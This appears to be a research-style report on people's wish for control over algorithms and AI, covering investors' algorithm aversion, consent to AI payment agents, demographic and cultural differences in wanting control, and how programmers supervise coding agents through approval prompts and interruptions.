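Experiments have had mixed results on whether investors object to algorithms. *Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020) reports five experiments with 3,828 participants in total. In three, people rated how acceptable it was for a human fund manager or an algorithm to decide which companies a fund should exclude or invest in more heavily. They rated the human higher in all three, for example by 3.48 to 2.58 on a five-point scale. Many of the companies were in morally controversial industries, but the gap was even larger for uncontroversial ones, so moral unease about algorithms can't fully explain the preference.

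When Niszczota and Kaszás paid a bonus for choosing the more accurate forecaster of share prices, 52% of participants chose an algorithm over a group of knowledgeable humans. In another experiment, they told participants that the two had performed about equally well overall, and 57% chose the humans. The bonus may explain the difference, but so could the information about past performance, because anyone who had assumed that the algorithm was better no longer had that reason to choose it. Participants also heard that accuracy might differ between industries, so some may have expected the humans to do better with the shares in question.

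A laboratory experiment at the University of Mannheim found no general aversion to algorithms. About a hundred students chose ten times between an algorithm and a human fund manager. The manager was the participant in their session who had scored best on a test of finance and numeracy. The students' earnings depended on their choices. When fees were equal, 56% chose the algorithm at the start, 44% midway and 63% at the end, after the algorithm had built up a small lead. Participants were no quicker to abandon the algorithm than the human after a mistake. When the human cost €1 more, about 5% of what a typical round earned, only 13% chose the human at the start.

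The findings conflict partly because the studies asked different types of questions. Asking whether an algorithm should be allowed to decide invites people to think about what is proper, while asking who should manage their money makes them think about returns. Real incentives probably also reduce aversion to algorithms, since neither experiment that paid participants for a good choice found an overall aversion.

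But incentives can't fully explain the difference. In *Algorithm Aversion as an Obstacle in the Establishment of Robo Advisors* (2022), Filiz, Judek and colleagues also paid participants by results. Their robo-adviser always made the choice with the highest expected payment, yet participants used it in only about 40% of cases and earned less as a result. Unlike the students in Mannheim, these participants could make the decisions themselves. People may therefore object more to giving up a decision than to having an algorithm make it. However, the tasks also differed, and overconfidence could produce the same result.

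Experience can correct some of that overconfidence. In Filiz's *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, participants forecast 40 times whether a share price would rise or fall, with help available from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. With feedback after every round and money at stake, they came to judge their own ability more accurately and became less averse to the algorithm. Feedback in real markets is rarely as clear. Even in the Mannheim experiment, participants responded to a manager's lucky results and largely ignored the quality of the decisions.

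People may also want a human more when they could lose money. *Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (Bizer and Filiz, 2024) found that when a decision carried a risk of loss, people were less willing to use an algorithm that outperformed a human expert. Investors might therefore be most inclined to drop an automated adviser when markets fall.

Accountability can also make people give up control. In *Delegation Decisions in Finance* (2022), clients preferred to delegate to an algorithm rather than a finance professional, and those who tended to shift blame onto others delegated more. Clients who made better decisions on their own delegated less, which makes sense if they expected to do well alone.

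### Paying for someone to talk to

Hybrid services combine software that manages the investments with a human adviser. The adviser can explain a loss, help with a pension plan or talk a nervous client out of selling everything. Clients can question the adviser and complain to them, but they don't have manual control, because neither they nor the adviser has to approve each trade.

Suppose having an adviser adds 0.25 percentage points to a service's annual fee. On $10,000 that would otherwise grow at 6% a year, the extra fee leaves the client with $1,479 less after 20 years, about a seventh of what the investor in the earlier example lost by managing the money alone. The adviser is worth the fee if they prevent mistakes that would cost the client a quarter of a point a year, which is plausible for someone who would otherwise trade heavily. For a client who would leave the account alone, the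 fee mostly buys reassurance and accountability.

Lack of personal contact is one of the main reasons people avoid robo-advisers, and investors who trust their human adviser seldom switch. Niszczota and Kaszás point out that some automated services charge considerably more for "ethical" portfolios because they need human fund managers to be involved. The extra charge pays for the managers' work as well as their presence, so it doesn't measure only how much clients value human control.

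### Letting an AI agent spend

AI agents that shop and pay bring the same choice to everyday spending. Adoption is still at an early stage, according to the IMF note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), so most of the evidence is about what people say they would allow agents to do.

The best survey is *AI Consumer Research* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British financial regulator. A polling firm questioned 5,026 people with bank accounts for it in April 2026. Only 13% would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, and 70% would not. Yet 20% were likely to use an AI that acts by itself within goals set beforehand, so at least a third of them had not agreed to the access that many such tools would need.

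Far fewer have granted it. About 15% of respondents already used AI for tasks such as budgeting or reviewing investments, and 14% of those users had given the AI ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. That is about 2% of everyone surveyed, and this access doesn't necessarily include permission to move money.

These consumers seem to care at least as much about safety and accountability as about control. The FCA found that 68% were highly concerned about misuse of their data, 67% about being left unprotected if something went wrong, 62% about costly mistakes and 59% about losing control over their money. Among regular AI users, 51% of those who trusted AI to admit ignorance and avoid misleading them wanted an autonomous financial tool, compared with 21% of the others. But 42% of the trusting group still worried about losing control of their money, compared with 57% of the others.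 Some of that remaining worry may come from attachment to control, though "losing control" could also mean losing the money.

Payment companies have asked more directly about purchases, but they have an interest in the answers. Digital Transactions (2026) reports a Visa survey of 2,000 American adults in which 58% were comfortable with AI comparing prices and 38% with it completing a purchase. *Half of consumers mistrust AI agents with card details* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey for the payments company Ecommpay, in which only 13.9% of shoppers in five European countries wanted an agent to complete purchases, even with their approval. People can be comfortable with a service they don't want, which may explain much of the difference between 38% and 13.9%.

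Spending limits appeal to more people than full authority does. In a survey by the payments company GoCardless, 34% of respondents wanted to approve every payment, 57% would let an AI spend up to £100 without asking, and fewer than 10% would allow more.

Someone who cared only about safety might well choose such a limit. Suppose an agent makes 40 purchases of £20 a month, and one in a hundred is a mistake that nobody refunds. The expected loss is 40 × £20 × 0.01 = £8 a month. At 30 seconds each, approving the purchases takes 20 minutes a month, which is worthwhile only for someone who values their time at less than £24 an hour, even if they catch every mistake. With the same error rate, spending 30 seconds checking a £2,000 purchase saves £20 on average. People who insist on approving the small purchases too must expect more mistakes, value their time less or want control for its own sake.

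How much a mistake costs an investor also depends on who has to put it right. In the FCA's survey, only 40% of consumers knew they would have no formal way to seek redress if they followed investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot and it went wrong. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 41% wrongly believed they could complain to the firm or take the case to the financial ombudsman. Some of them may be trusting AI with their money because of this belief.

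## Which groups of people insist most on control?

Women, older people and people with less education tend to trust machines less than others do, but mostly they don't insist more on control. In American surveys, groups that differ widely in how much they trust a machine often want control over it about equally. Education is an exception, because more educated Americans worry less about AI but more often want control over it. Professionals are another exception, because doctors and pilots have reasons to keep control that their patients and passengers lack.

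To separate trust from the wish for control, researchers need to ask the same people about both. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) asked 5,023 American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited, and whether they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Wanting more control in this sense is broader than wanting manual control, because someone may just want to switch off an AI feature or keep their data out of it. The table compares the survey's results with those from studies of cars and medicine.

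| Groups compared | Trust or worry | Wish for control | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, cars | Very concerned about riding: 43% and 31% | Want a wheel or other controls: 96% and 93% | Schoettle and Sivak |
| Women and men, medicine | Women trusted visits with AI less | No significant difference in the value of a clinician | Bracic and colleagues |
| Women and men, AI in daily life | More concerned than excited: 55% and 45% | Want more control: 60% and 62% | Kennedy and colleagues |
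| Aged 60 or over and under 30, cars | Very concerned about riding: 45% and 26% | Want controls: 95% and 94% | Schoettle and Sivak |
| Aged 65 or over and under 30, AI in daily life | More concerned than excited: 56% and 47% | Want more control: 59% and 59% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| High school or less and postgraduates, AI in daily life | More concerned than excited: 54% and 43% | Want more control: 51% and 69% | Kennedy and colleagues |
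| Lower and higher incomes, cars | People with higher incomes felt more comfortable | A modest difference | Batur and Pendyala |
| Past riders and others, cars | Comfortable riding alone: 72% and 21% | No difference in wanting a manual takeover | Batur and Pendyala |
| Physicians in China (no comparison group) | 78% expected to be ready for prescribing AI within five years | 66% put their autonomy ahead of the AI's performance | Zhang and colleagues |

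### Men and women

Women have been more afraid than men of self-driving cars since before most people could ride in one. In a AAA survey covered in Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016), 81% of women and 67% of men were afraid to ride in one. Two years later the figures were 73% and 52%, according to Fortune (2018), so the gap had grown from 14 points to 21.

Men are also more likely to have tried the cars. Batur and Pendyala found that 10.2% of men and 4.1% of women had ridden in one. But this can't explain much of a gap that size. Even if riding caused the whole 51-point difference in comfort between past riders and others, men's extra riding would make them only about 3 points more comfortable on average (0.061 × 51).

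The same is true of chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), women are now about as likely as men to use them (47% and 50%), though men are still more likely to use them daily. Yet 17% of women expect AI to be good for them personally over the next 20 years, compared with 29% of men.

Women don't seem to want more control than men do. The best evidence comes from the rash experiment, in which a clinician's presence raised the chance that people would pick a visit. Bracic and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of this effect between men and women. Judging by the margin of error for the whole sample, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two percentage points, but would probably have detected one of five.

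The car survey is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Nearly everyone wanted controls, which left little room for the sexes to differ. Only 3.8% of women and 7.2% of men turned the controls down, so women's odds of wanting them were about twice men's (about 25 to 1, compared with 13 to 1). Women's odds of being very concerned about riding were about 1.7 times men's. By this measure, the gap in the wish for control was at least as large as the gap in trust. However, only about 12 women and 22 men refused the controls, so chance could plausibly explain the difference.

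Men seem to manage their investments more actively than women. In Barber and Odean's study, trading cost men about 50% more than it cost women. If men trade more because they overrate their own judgement, as Barber and Odean think, the difference comes from a mistaken belief rather than attachment to control. The trading records also don't show whether men would be less willing than women to let someone else manage their money.

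### Older and younger people

Older drivers are less willing to use self-driving cars. KQAK, a local radio station, reports a AAA survey in which 13% of baby boomers would ride in a robotaxi, compared with 27% of millennials. But age makes little difference to whether people want a steering wheel. In the survey by Schoettle and Sivak, people aged 30 to 44 were the most likely to want controls in a self-driving car, at 96.3%, and every other age group was within about three points of that.

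Age did matter when people chose what kind of car to own. About 56% of people aged 60 or over preferred a car with no self-driving ability, compared with 35% of those aged 30 to 44. Rejecting automation altogether shows a stronger insistence on control than accepting a free steering wheel. But distrust could also explain much of the age gap, because a quarter of the oldest group were very concerned about riding even in a partially self-driving car, compared with about a tenth of those aged 30 to 44.

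In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, equal shares of adults under 30 and adults aged 65 or over wanted more control over AI, but 32% of the older group weren't sure whether they did, compared with 12% of the younger group. Among people who had an opinion, 89% of the older group and 67% of the younger group wanted more control.

Older people seem to want control more, but they also start with less of it. About 74% of them felt they had little or no control over whether AI is part of their lives, compared with 42% of people under 30. A question about wanting *more* control measures the gap between what people have and what they want, so if a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old want the same amount, the 70-year-old is more likely to say yes.

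Concern about AI has also risen quickly among young adults. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of people under 30 who are more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in June 2026. Among people aged 65 or over, it rose from 43% to 59%, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 4.

Young people worry about AI despite being familiar with it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over. Young adults are also much more likely to feel very confident using them, yet 48% expect AI to harm society, the highest share of any age group. Concern about jobs is probably part of the reason, since the share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from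 61% to 73% in two years.

Someone who fears losing their job to AI may still trust a chatbot's answers completely. That person has little reason to want to approve each step an AI agent takes, since doing so wouldn't stop an employer from replacing them. But they may want a say in where companies use AI, which would fit a general wish for more control.

### Education and income

Americans with more education are more willing to use AI and also want more control over it. Kennedy and colleagues found that 14% of postgraduates would refuse all help from AI with everyday tasks, compared with 36% of people with a high school education or less. Yet 69% of postgraduates wanted more control, compared with 51% of people with less education. More than half of the postgraduates must therefore have been willing to accept some help from AI and also wanted more control over it.

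Much of the difference between education groups in wanting more control comes from people who were unsure. About 31% of the less educated group weren't sure whether they wanted more control, compared with 16% of postgraduates. Among those who had an opinion, 75% of the less educated group and 82% of postgraduates wanted more, a gap of about 7 points, compared with 18 when unsure respondents are included. Postgraduates were also more likely to have heard a lot about AI (60% compared with 38%), so they may have had more chances to think about the question.

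Changes over time fit this explanation. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of all adults who wanted more control rose from 55% to 61%, and the share who were unsure about control fell from 26% to 21%. The share who were more concerned than excited hardly changed. As people learn more about AI, more of them may decide they want control over it without becoming more worried.

In the transport survey, people with a graduate degree were about three times as likely to feel comfortable around self-driving cars as people with a high school education or less. Education and income made less difference to the attitudes Batur and Pendyala measured, including the wish to be able to take over manually. Among people with the highest incomes, 12.6% had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.4% of those with the lowest. Batur and Pendyala attribute this gap partly to prices and to where the companies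 operate, so some of the effect of income may come from access to the cars.

Education isn't always linked to trust in AI, though. Busch and colleagues surveyed hospital patients and found that neither education nor age was significantly linked to their general views of AI in medicine.

### Experience, knowledge and health

Drivers are more likely to trust features they have used. In the 2016 AAA survey, 73% of drivers whose cars had adaptive cruise control (which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead) trusted it, compared with 47% of other drivers. Some of them presumably bought the feature because they already trusted it.

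People who want to be able to override a self-driving car for safety might still want this after experience has made them trust the car more, because ordinary rides show only how it behaves when things go well. Twenty smooth rides give a passenger good reason to think failures are rare, but don't show whether an override would help in one.

Knowledge of AI has a similar effect among patients. Busch and colleagues found that 77% of patients who called themselves AI experts were confident that AI could improve health care, compared with 36% of those who had never heard of AI. The groups differed less in their concern that AI could replace human doctors, which was shared by 52% of the experts and 62% of those with no knowledge of AI. This second difference is less certain than the first because only about 200 patients called themselves experts.

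Health also made a large difference to trust. Half of the patients in very good health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26% of those in very poor health. Very ill patients have more at stake, so they have reason to be careful. Busch and colleagues also suggest that depression or bad experiences with health care may make them more sceptical of new technology in general.

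### Can a personality test predict who will refuse to delegate?

Two people of the same age, sex and education can still differ in how much control they want. Psychologists measure this with a questionnaire on the desirability of control, which Burger and Cooper published in 1979. It asks people how well 20 statements describe them, about things like making their own decisions and avoiding situations where others tell them what to do.

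Locus of control, a concept developed by the psychologist Julian Rotter, is a person's belief about what determines the events in their life. People with an internal locus think it is mostly their own actions, while people with an external locus think it is luck, fate or powerful people. This belief is separate from the desire for control. A nervous passenger, for example, may badly want to drive and still think that most crashes are bad luck.

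In the rule for keeping control, people high in desirability of control should have a higher *v*, the value of control for its own sake. People with an internal locus of control should instead expect better outcomes when they act for themselves. An internal locus therefore gives them no reason to sacrifice anything for a choice that can't affect the outcome, whereas a strong desire for control does.

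Yet neither kind of questionnaire predicted how much people would pay for such a choice in the lottery experiment by Freundt and colleagues, which is surprising for the desire for control but not for locus of control. People do seem to differ in lasting ways, because principals in the Zurich experiment who paid more for control in one game tended to pay more in others. The questionnaires may not measure those differences, or they may measure how people feel about their jobs and relationships, which matter far more to them than a lottery. A test with driving or medical decisions could show whether the questionnaires predict behavior better when people care about the choice.

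### Why professionals are different

Professionals' expertise gives them a safety reason to keep control. A pilot or doctor may notice a problem that the machine misses, and is more likely than a passenger or patient to know when to step in. But expertise can make people overconfident, and someone who is good at a task isn't necessarily good at catching a machine's mistakes.

Professionals also have a livelihood to protect. A patient gets a diagnosis whether a radiologist or an AI reads the scan, but a radiologist who lets the AI read it may lose part of the job. This motive is hard to separate from expertise, because people usually earn their living from what they do well.

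Legal liability can give professionals a reason to keep control even when an AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an AI misses 2 tumours in every 1,000 scans and a radiologist misses 3. If she would pay the same damages for a missed tumour whether she or the AI read the scan, liability gives her a reason to use the AI. But if courts award twice as much against doctors who relied on a machine, the AI's 2 mistakes cost her as much as 4 of her own. She would then pay less by reading the scans herself, even though more of her patients' tumours would be missed.

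Judging by the surveys by Ahmad and colleagues, doctors seem to expect more of the blame than the public would give them. That may be one reason most of the Chinese physicians put their autonomy ahead of the AI's performance.

Surveys of retired pilots and doctors could help separate these motives. Retirees keep much of their expertise, but they can no longer lose their jobs or be sued over new decisions. If they wanted human control as much as working professionals do, livelihood and liability would probably not be the main reasons.

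## Does the wish for control differ between cultures?

Most people in the surveys so far were American or European, and people elsewhere may feel differently about control. Chinese respondents care somewhat less about controlling AI than European Americans, and Indian passengers object less than American ones to an airliner with no pilot. But these are mostly differences of degree. In an experiment that put a price on control, French and Japanese students placed about the same value on not delegating a decision to a machine. Researchers have also found it much easier to show that countries differ than that culture is the reason.

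### Controlling AI or connecting with it

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, start from two models of the self. People with an independent model see themselves as separate from their surroundings and act on those surroundings to reach their own goals. People with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to others and to the things around them, and adjust to both. The researchers predict that the first group will want AI that stays in the background and follows instructions, while the second will be more willing to accept AI that takes the initiative and will want more of a relationship with it. Earlier research associates the independent model with European Americans, the interdependent model with Chinese people, and a mixture of the two with African Americans.

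A pilot survey tested this assumption on 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people. Respondents chose their ideal relationship between a person and the environment from seven pictures, which ranged from the environment strongly influencing the person (1) to the person strongly influencing the environment (7). The averages were 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese respondents.

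The main survey had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read about one of six imagined AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that detects errors on an assembly line. They rated how important it is for people to control what the AI does and to feel connected with it. They also made nine choices between a more passive and a more active AI, such as one with little autonomy and one with autonomy.

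| Answer | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preference for active AI (1 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

Culture made the least difference to control. European Americans valued control more than Chinese respondents did by about half a standard deviation, which means a randomly chosen European American would value it more than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent only about 65% of the time. The Chinese average was also well above the middle of the scale. The groups differed more on autonomy, which 76% of Chinese respondents wanted their ideal AI to have, compared with 48% of African Americans and 28% of European Americans.

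African Americans valued control over AI about as much as European Americans did, but wanted more connection with it. People can therefore want both, and designers can build an AI that users can both overrule and relate to.

The Chinese sample was younger and included more men, but adjusting for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI only reduced the gap in desired control from 0.49 to 0.44 points. A bigger weakness is that the main survey didn't measure respondents' models of the self, so it shows that the groups differ, but not that people with a more interdependent model want less control. The question about control also didn't cover respondents' reasons, so they may have been thinking of accidents or of who would be held responsible for them.

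Some Chinese groups do care about control. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Chinese physicians, and most put their own autonomy ahead of an AI's performance.

### Pilots from twelve nations

Airline pilots are easier to compare across countries because they do the same job in similar aircraft. *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation* (Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt, 1997) surveyed 5,879 airline pilots in 12 nations. Pilots' agreement with statements about automation varied far more between nations than between airlines, and it varied most on statements about preference and enthusiasm for automation.

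Differences between employers therefore can't easily explain the differences between countries. But pilots in one country often share a regulator and flight schools as well as a culture, and any of these could shape their views.

Earlier studies found that Asian pilots liked and relied on automation more than Western pilots did, according to *Third-Culture Kid Pilots and Multi-Cultural Identity Effects on Pilots' Attitudes* (Chan and Harris, 2019). One explanation was that individualistic pilots felt automation took away their freedom to fly the aircraft. If so, their attitude reflected an attachment to control.

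Chan and Harris surveyed 106 pilots at a single airline in Hong Kong. Of these, 47 had a Western background, 21 had an Asian one, and 38 had grown up between cultures, for example with Asian parents in a Western country. The pilots in this last group were about as individualistic as the Western pilots, but their preference for automation fell between those of the other two groups. If individualism alone explained the preference, they should have matched the Western pilots.

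Work experience could explain the pattern instead. Before joining the airline, 94% of the Western pilots had flown for another one, compared with 47% of those raised between cultures and 14% of the Asian pilots. The three groups rank in the same order on this experience as on automation. Pilots whose previous airline encouraged hand flying may have kept the habit.

Hutchins, Holder and Pérez (2002) reviewed this research for Boeing in *Culture and Flight Deck Operations*. According to *What Do Cultural Dimensions Reveal about Flight Deck Operations?*, they call the predominant approach essentialism, the view that culture becomes a permanent part of a person early in life and then shows in their behaviour. They propose paying attention to context instead. This fits the finding by Hutchins's research group that pilots' opinions of automation partly repeat what people in the profession generally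 say. A survey of twelve nations might similarly pick up what pilots in each country usually say about automation, which may differ from how they use it.

### Passengers from India and the United States

Rice, Kraemer and colleagues (2014), in *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions*, asked 104 Americans and 97 Indians to imagine three kinds of flight, controlled by a pilot in the cockpit, a pilot on the ground, or an autopilot with no human involved. Participants rated their comfort, trust and willingness from −3 to +3, with themselves, their child or a colleague as the passenger.

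Both groups rated the pilot in the cockpit positively, and the remote pilot and the autopilot negatively. Neither group rated the remote pilot any better than the autopilot, so having a human in control was not enough for them. They may have wanted a pilot who shared the danger, or they may have doubted that the radio link would hold.

Indians were generally less positive than Americans about the pilot in the cockpit and less negative about the alternatives. This could mean that they cared less about having a pilot on board, or only that they avoided the ends of the scale. If Americans rated the two options +2 and −2, and Indians felt the same but halved every rating, the Indians' +1 and −1 would look like a weaker preference.

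A later experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. In *How Nationality, Weather, Wind, and Distance Affect Consumer Willingness to Fly*, Ragbir, Baugh and colleagues (2018) asked 161 Americans and 137 Indians about flights with no pilot on board, which someone on the ground could take over in an emergency. Indians were more willing to fly in all 12 combinations of weather, wind and distance. Their ratings were generally positive except in the most extreme conditions, while Americans' ratings were generally negative except in perfect ones. Halving a negative rating can't make it positive, though a habit of giving agreeable answers could.

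Yet when participants listed the disadvantages of an autopilot, 80% of Indians' comments concerned the absence of a human pilot, particularly in an emergency, compared with 54% of Americans'. In 30% of their comments, Americans said that computers malfunction, get hacked or don't deserve trust. So Indians seemed more willing to fly without a pilot even though they saw the same drawback. Similarly, Americans who have ridden in self-driving cars trust them more but still want to be able to take over.

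In *Perceptions of Cockpit Configurations* (Mehta, Rice and colleagues, 2017), 433 people from India and the United States were least willing to fly with no pilots, and Americans were much less willing to do so than Indians. Indian men were also less willing to fly with two women as pilots than with other human crews.

Rice and colleagues suggest that people in a collectivist culture such as India's are more willing to trust a technology that the authorities have declared safe. That would be a difference in beliefs about safety, which belongs in the bracketed part of the rule for keeping control. It wouldn't show that Indians are less attached to control.

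Ward (2020), in *Safety Systems, Culture, and Passengers' Willingness to Fly in Autonomous Air Taxis*, again found Indians more willing to fly than Americans. Ward also tested whether two aspects of cultural orientation explain why safety systems such as a parachute affect willingness, and found that they did not. It is still unknown whether they explain the gap between the countries.

The makeup of the samples could explain some of that gap. Rice, Ragbir, Mehta and their colleagues all recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and Indians who earn money there are probably more used to technology than most other Indians. Women made up 34% of the Indians and 51% of the Americans in the first experiment, and 29% and 45% in the weather experiment. If women are warier of pilotless planes, as American women are of self-driving cars, a sample with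 fewer women will look more willing to fly in them.

### Keeping a decision from a machine

Choices about money avoid the problem of rating scales. Ferreira and colleagues compared what students would accept for gambles with and without the right to decide. They expected French students to value that right more than Japanese students. When another person would otherwise decide, the French students valued it at 41 points and the Japanese students at 19. But when a computer program would otherwise decide, the averages were 37 points in France and 41 in Japan, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

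The margin of error around that difference runs from about 17 points in Japan's favour to about 8 in France's. A large French lead is therefore unlikely, at least among students like these. The gap between the countries seems to depend on having another person in the game, so it may be weak evidence about handing work to software.

To make the countries comparable, Ferreira and colleagues ran the experiment in two cities in each country, had the instructions translated and then translated back, and adjusted for sex, field of study and reasoning ability. They still warn that students may be among the most westernised people in Japan, so differences in the wider population could be larger.

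Even when control would pass to another person, the results don't show a clear split between East and West. The Swiss students in the original experiment valued control at 27 points, and Ferreira and colleagues could not rule out that the Swiss and Japanese values were the same.

### What newer surveys ask

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that few studies directly compare what people in different cultures want from AI, and that most measure attitudes or trust instead. In one study it cites, sex, age and education were strongly linked to attitudes, while national culture mattered less.

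*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is closer to the topic of control. It reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries with different political and economic systems. People in all seven strongly supported regulating AI and put safety ahead of innovation. They also generally preferred public governance to self-regulation by companies, though the strength of these preferences varied by country. But someone can want the government to oversee AI companies and still let an AI agent work unsupervised. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed only Americans about delegating to agents. Busch and colleagues asked patients in 43 countries who should make a diagnosis, and a majority overall chose doctors, but the countries could still differ widely.

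When newer studies find differences, these don't always follow the East-West divide that the theory of the self suggests. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), people in Japan, South Korea, the United States and Germany saw an AI as less humanlike than did people in India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Brazil and Mexico. If connection with AI depends on seeing it as humanlike, results from China may not carry over to Japan.

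Cultural differences also depend on the kind of machine. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) found no difference between China, Europe and the United States in how acceptable people considered conventional traffic surveillance, but Chinese participants were more accepting when the surveillance involved AI. Culture could explain this, but so could more experience with such systems or more trust in whoever runs them.

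Opinions can also change faster than cultures do. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two survey waves, one before the boom and one after, on how much human control various decisions need. Respondents said only humans should decide in 18% of answers in the first wave and 25.5% in the second. If one country were surveyed before the boom and another after it, such a change could look like a cultural difference.

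### How to show that culture is the cause

Comparing two countries can't isolate the effect of culture, because they differ in many other ways too. Researchers would need to measure people's models of the self and their wish for control in the same survey, then check whether the two are correlated within each country.

In the data from Ge and colleagues, European Americans scored 0.85 points higher than Chinese respondents on the picture scale and 0.49 points higher on the importance of control. For the first gap to explain all of the second, each point on the picture scale would have to add 0.49 / 0.85 ≈ 0.58 points to the importance of control. Given how widely answers varied within each group, that implies a correlation of about 0.8, which is unusually high for two survey questions. The picture scale therefore probably can't explain the whole gap in the importance of control, although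 a more precise measure of the self might explain more of it.

Asking people to choose between systems instead of rating them would prevent cultural differences in the use of rating scales from affecting the results. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used this method to study ethical principles with 829 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China. A similar experiment could ask people to choose between an AI agent with an approval button and one without, state how often each makes mistakes, and vary the price.

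An experiment could also randomly vary which culture people have in mind. Ge and colleagues note that people with two cultural backgrounds can switch between them depending on the situation. Researchers could remind each such person of one background, chosen at random, and then let them decide whether to hand a task to a machine. If the reminder changed their choices, differences in income, schooling or access to technology couldn't be the reason, because the same kinds of people would be in both groups.

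## How closely do people supervise AI agents in practice?

Most Americans want more control over AI, but programmers who use coding agents tend to stop approving each step as they gain experience. Many of them still watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. Programmers who keep approving each step rarely refuse anything, and in a test with 1,053 people they let through most of the dangerous commands.

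### What people say they want

In the survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 61% of American adults wanted more control over AI in their lives, while 17% were comfortable with the control they had. 73% would let AI help with everyday tasks at least a little, though only 13% would let it help a lot. At least 34% therefore wanted more control but would still accept some help.

This broad wish for control is weak evidence of how closely someone would supervise their own agent. Surveys of companies have the same problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that 86% of business leaders think full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority. A company might want this to keep its data from competitors and still let its agents work unsupervised.

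Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked about specific tasks. In early 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs, 844 in all, on a "Human Agency Scale":

- **H1:** The agent does the whole task alone.
- **H2:** The agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
- **H3:** Person and agent are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone.
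- **H4:** The agent can't complete the task successfully without human input.
- **H5:** The agent needs a person involved all the time.

H3 was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations. Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate how much human involvement the tasks required. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for the remaining quarter or so.

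Shao and colleagues describe the workers' ratings as the involvement they desire, but the question was how much collaboration they would *need* to complete the task effectively. Someone who loves a task but thinks an agent could do it alone should answer H1. The gap between workers and experts may therefore come mostly from different beliefs about what agents can do rather than from attachment to control.

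They came closer to measuring attachment when they asked workers how much they would want an AI to do a task for them if it could do the whole task. Workers leaned towards automation for 46.1% of tasks. They were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22), though both correlations are fairly weak. Workers in the arts, design and media favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks, and several said they wanted to keep the creative work for themselves.

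### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

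Auto-approval and interruptions can both rise because approving commands and interrupting the agent are two ways of exercising the same control. A programmer in Manual mode can deny a command she dislikes when the prompt appears, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, she moves from being a human in the loop to a human on the loop, and interrupting becomes her main way of stopping a mistake.

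That switch probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because people would have to interrupt about twenty times as often when they don't approve actions as when they do. If they interrupted 1% of turns with approval and 21% without it, doubling the share of sessions without approval from 20% to 40% would raise the average from 5% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21%) to 9% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21%). Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks and have a better sense of when to step in.

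The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published the data in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users might also have preferred fewer prompts from their first week.

Users rarely seem to interrupt agents out of a desire for control. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the software, in only 7%, and some of them were probably being careful rather than trying to keep control.

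Users who don't manually approve any actions still hear from the agent often. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and on complex tasks Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, had grown to over 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people would watch a turn that long from start to finish.

### Commands and plans

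Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but a careful reader would also approve nearly all the prompts because most commands are harmless.

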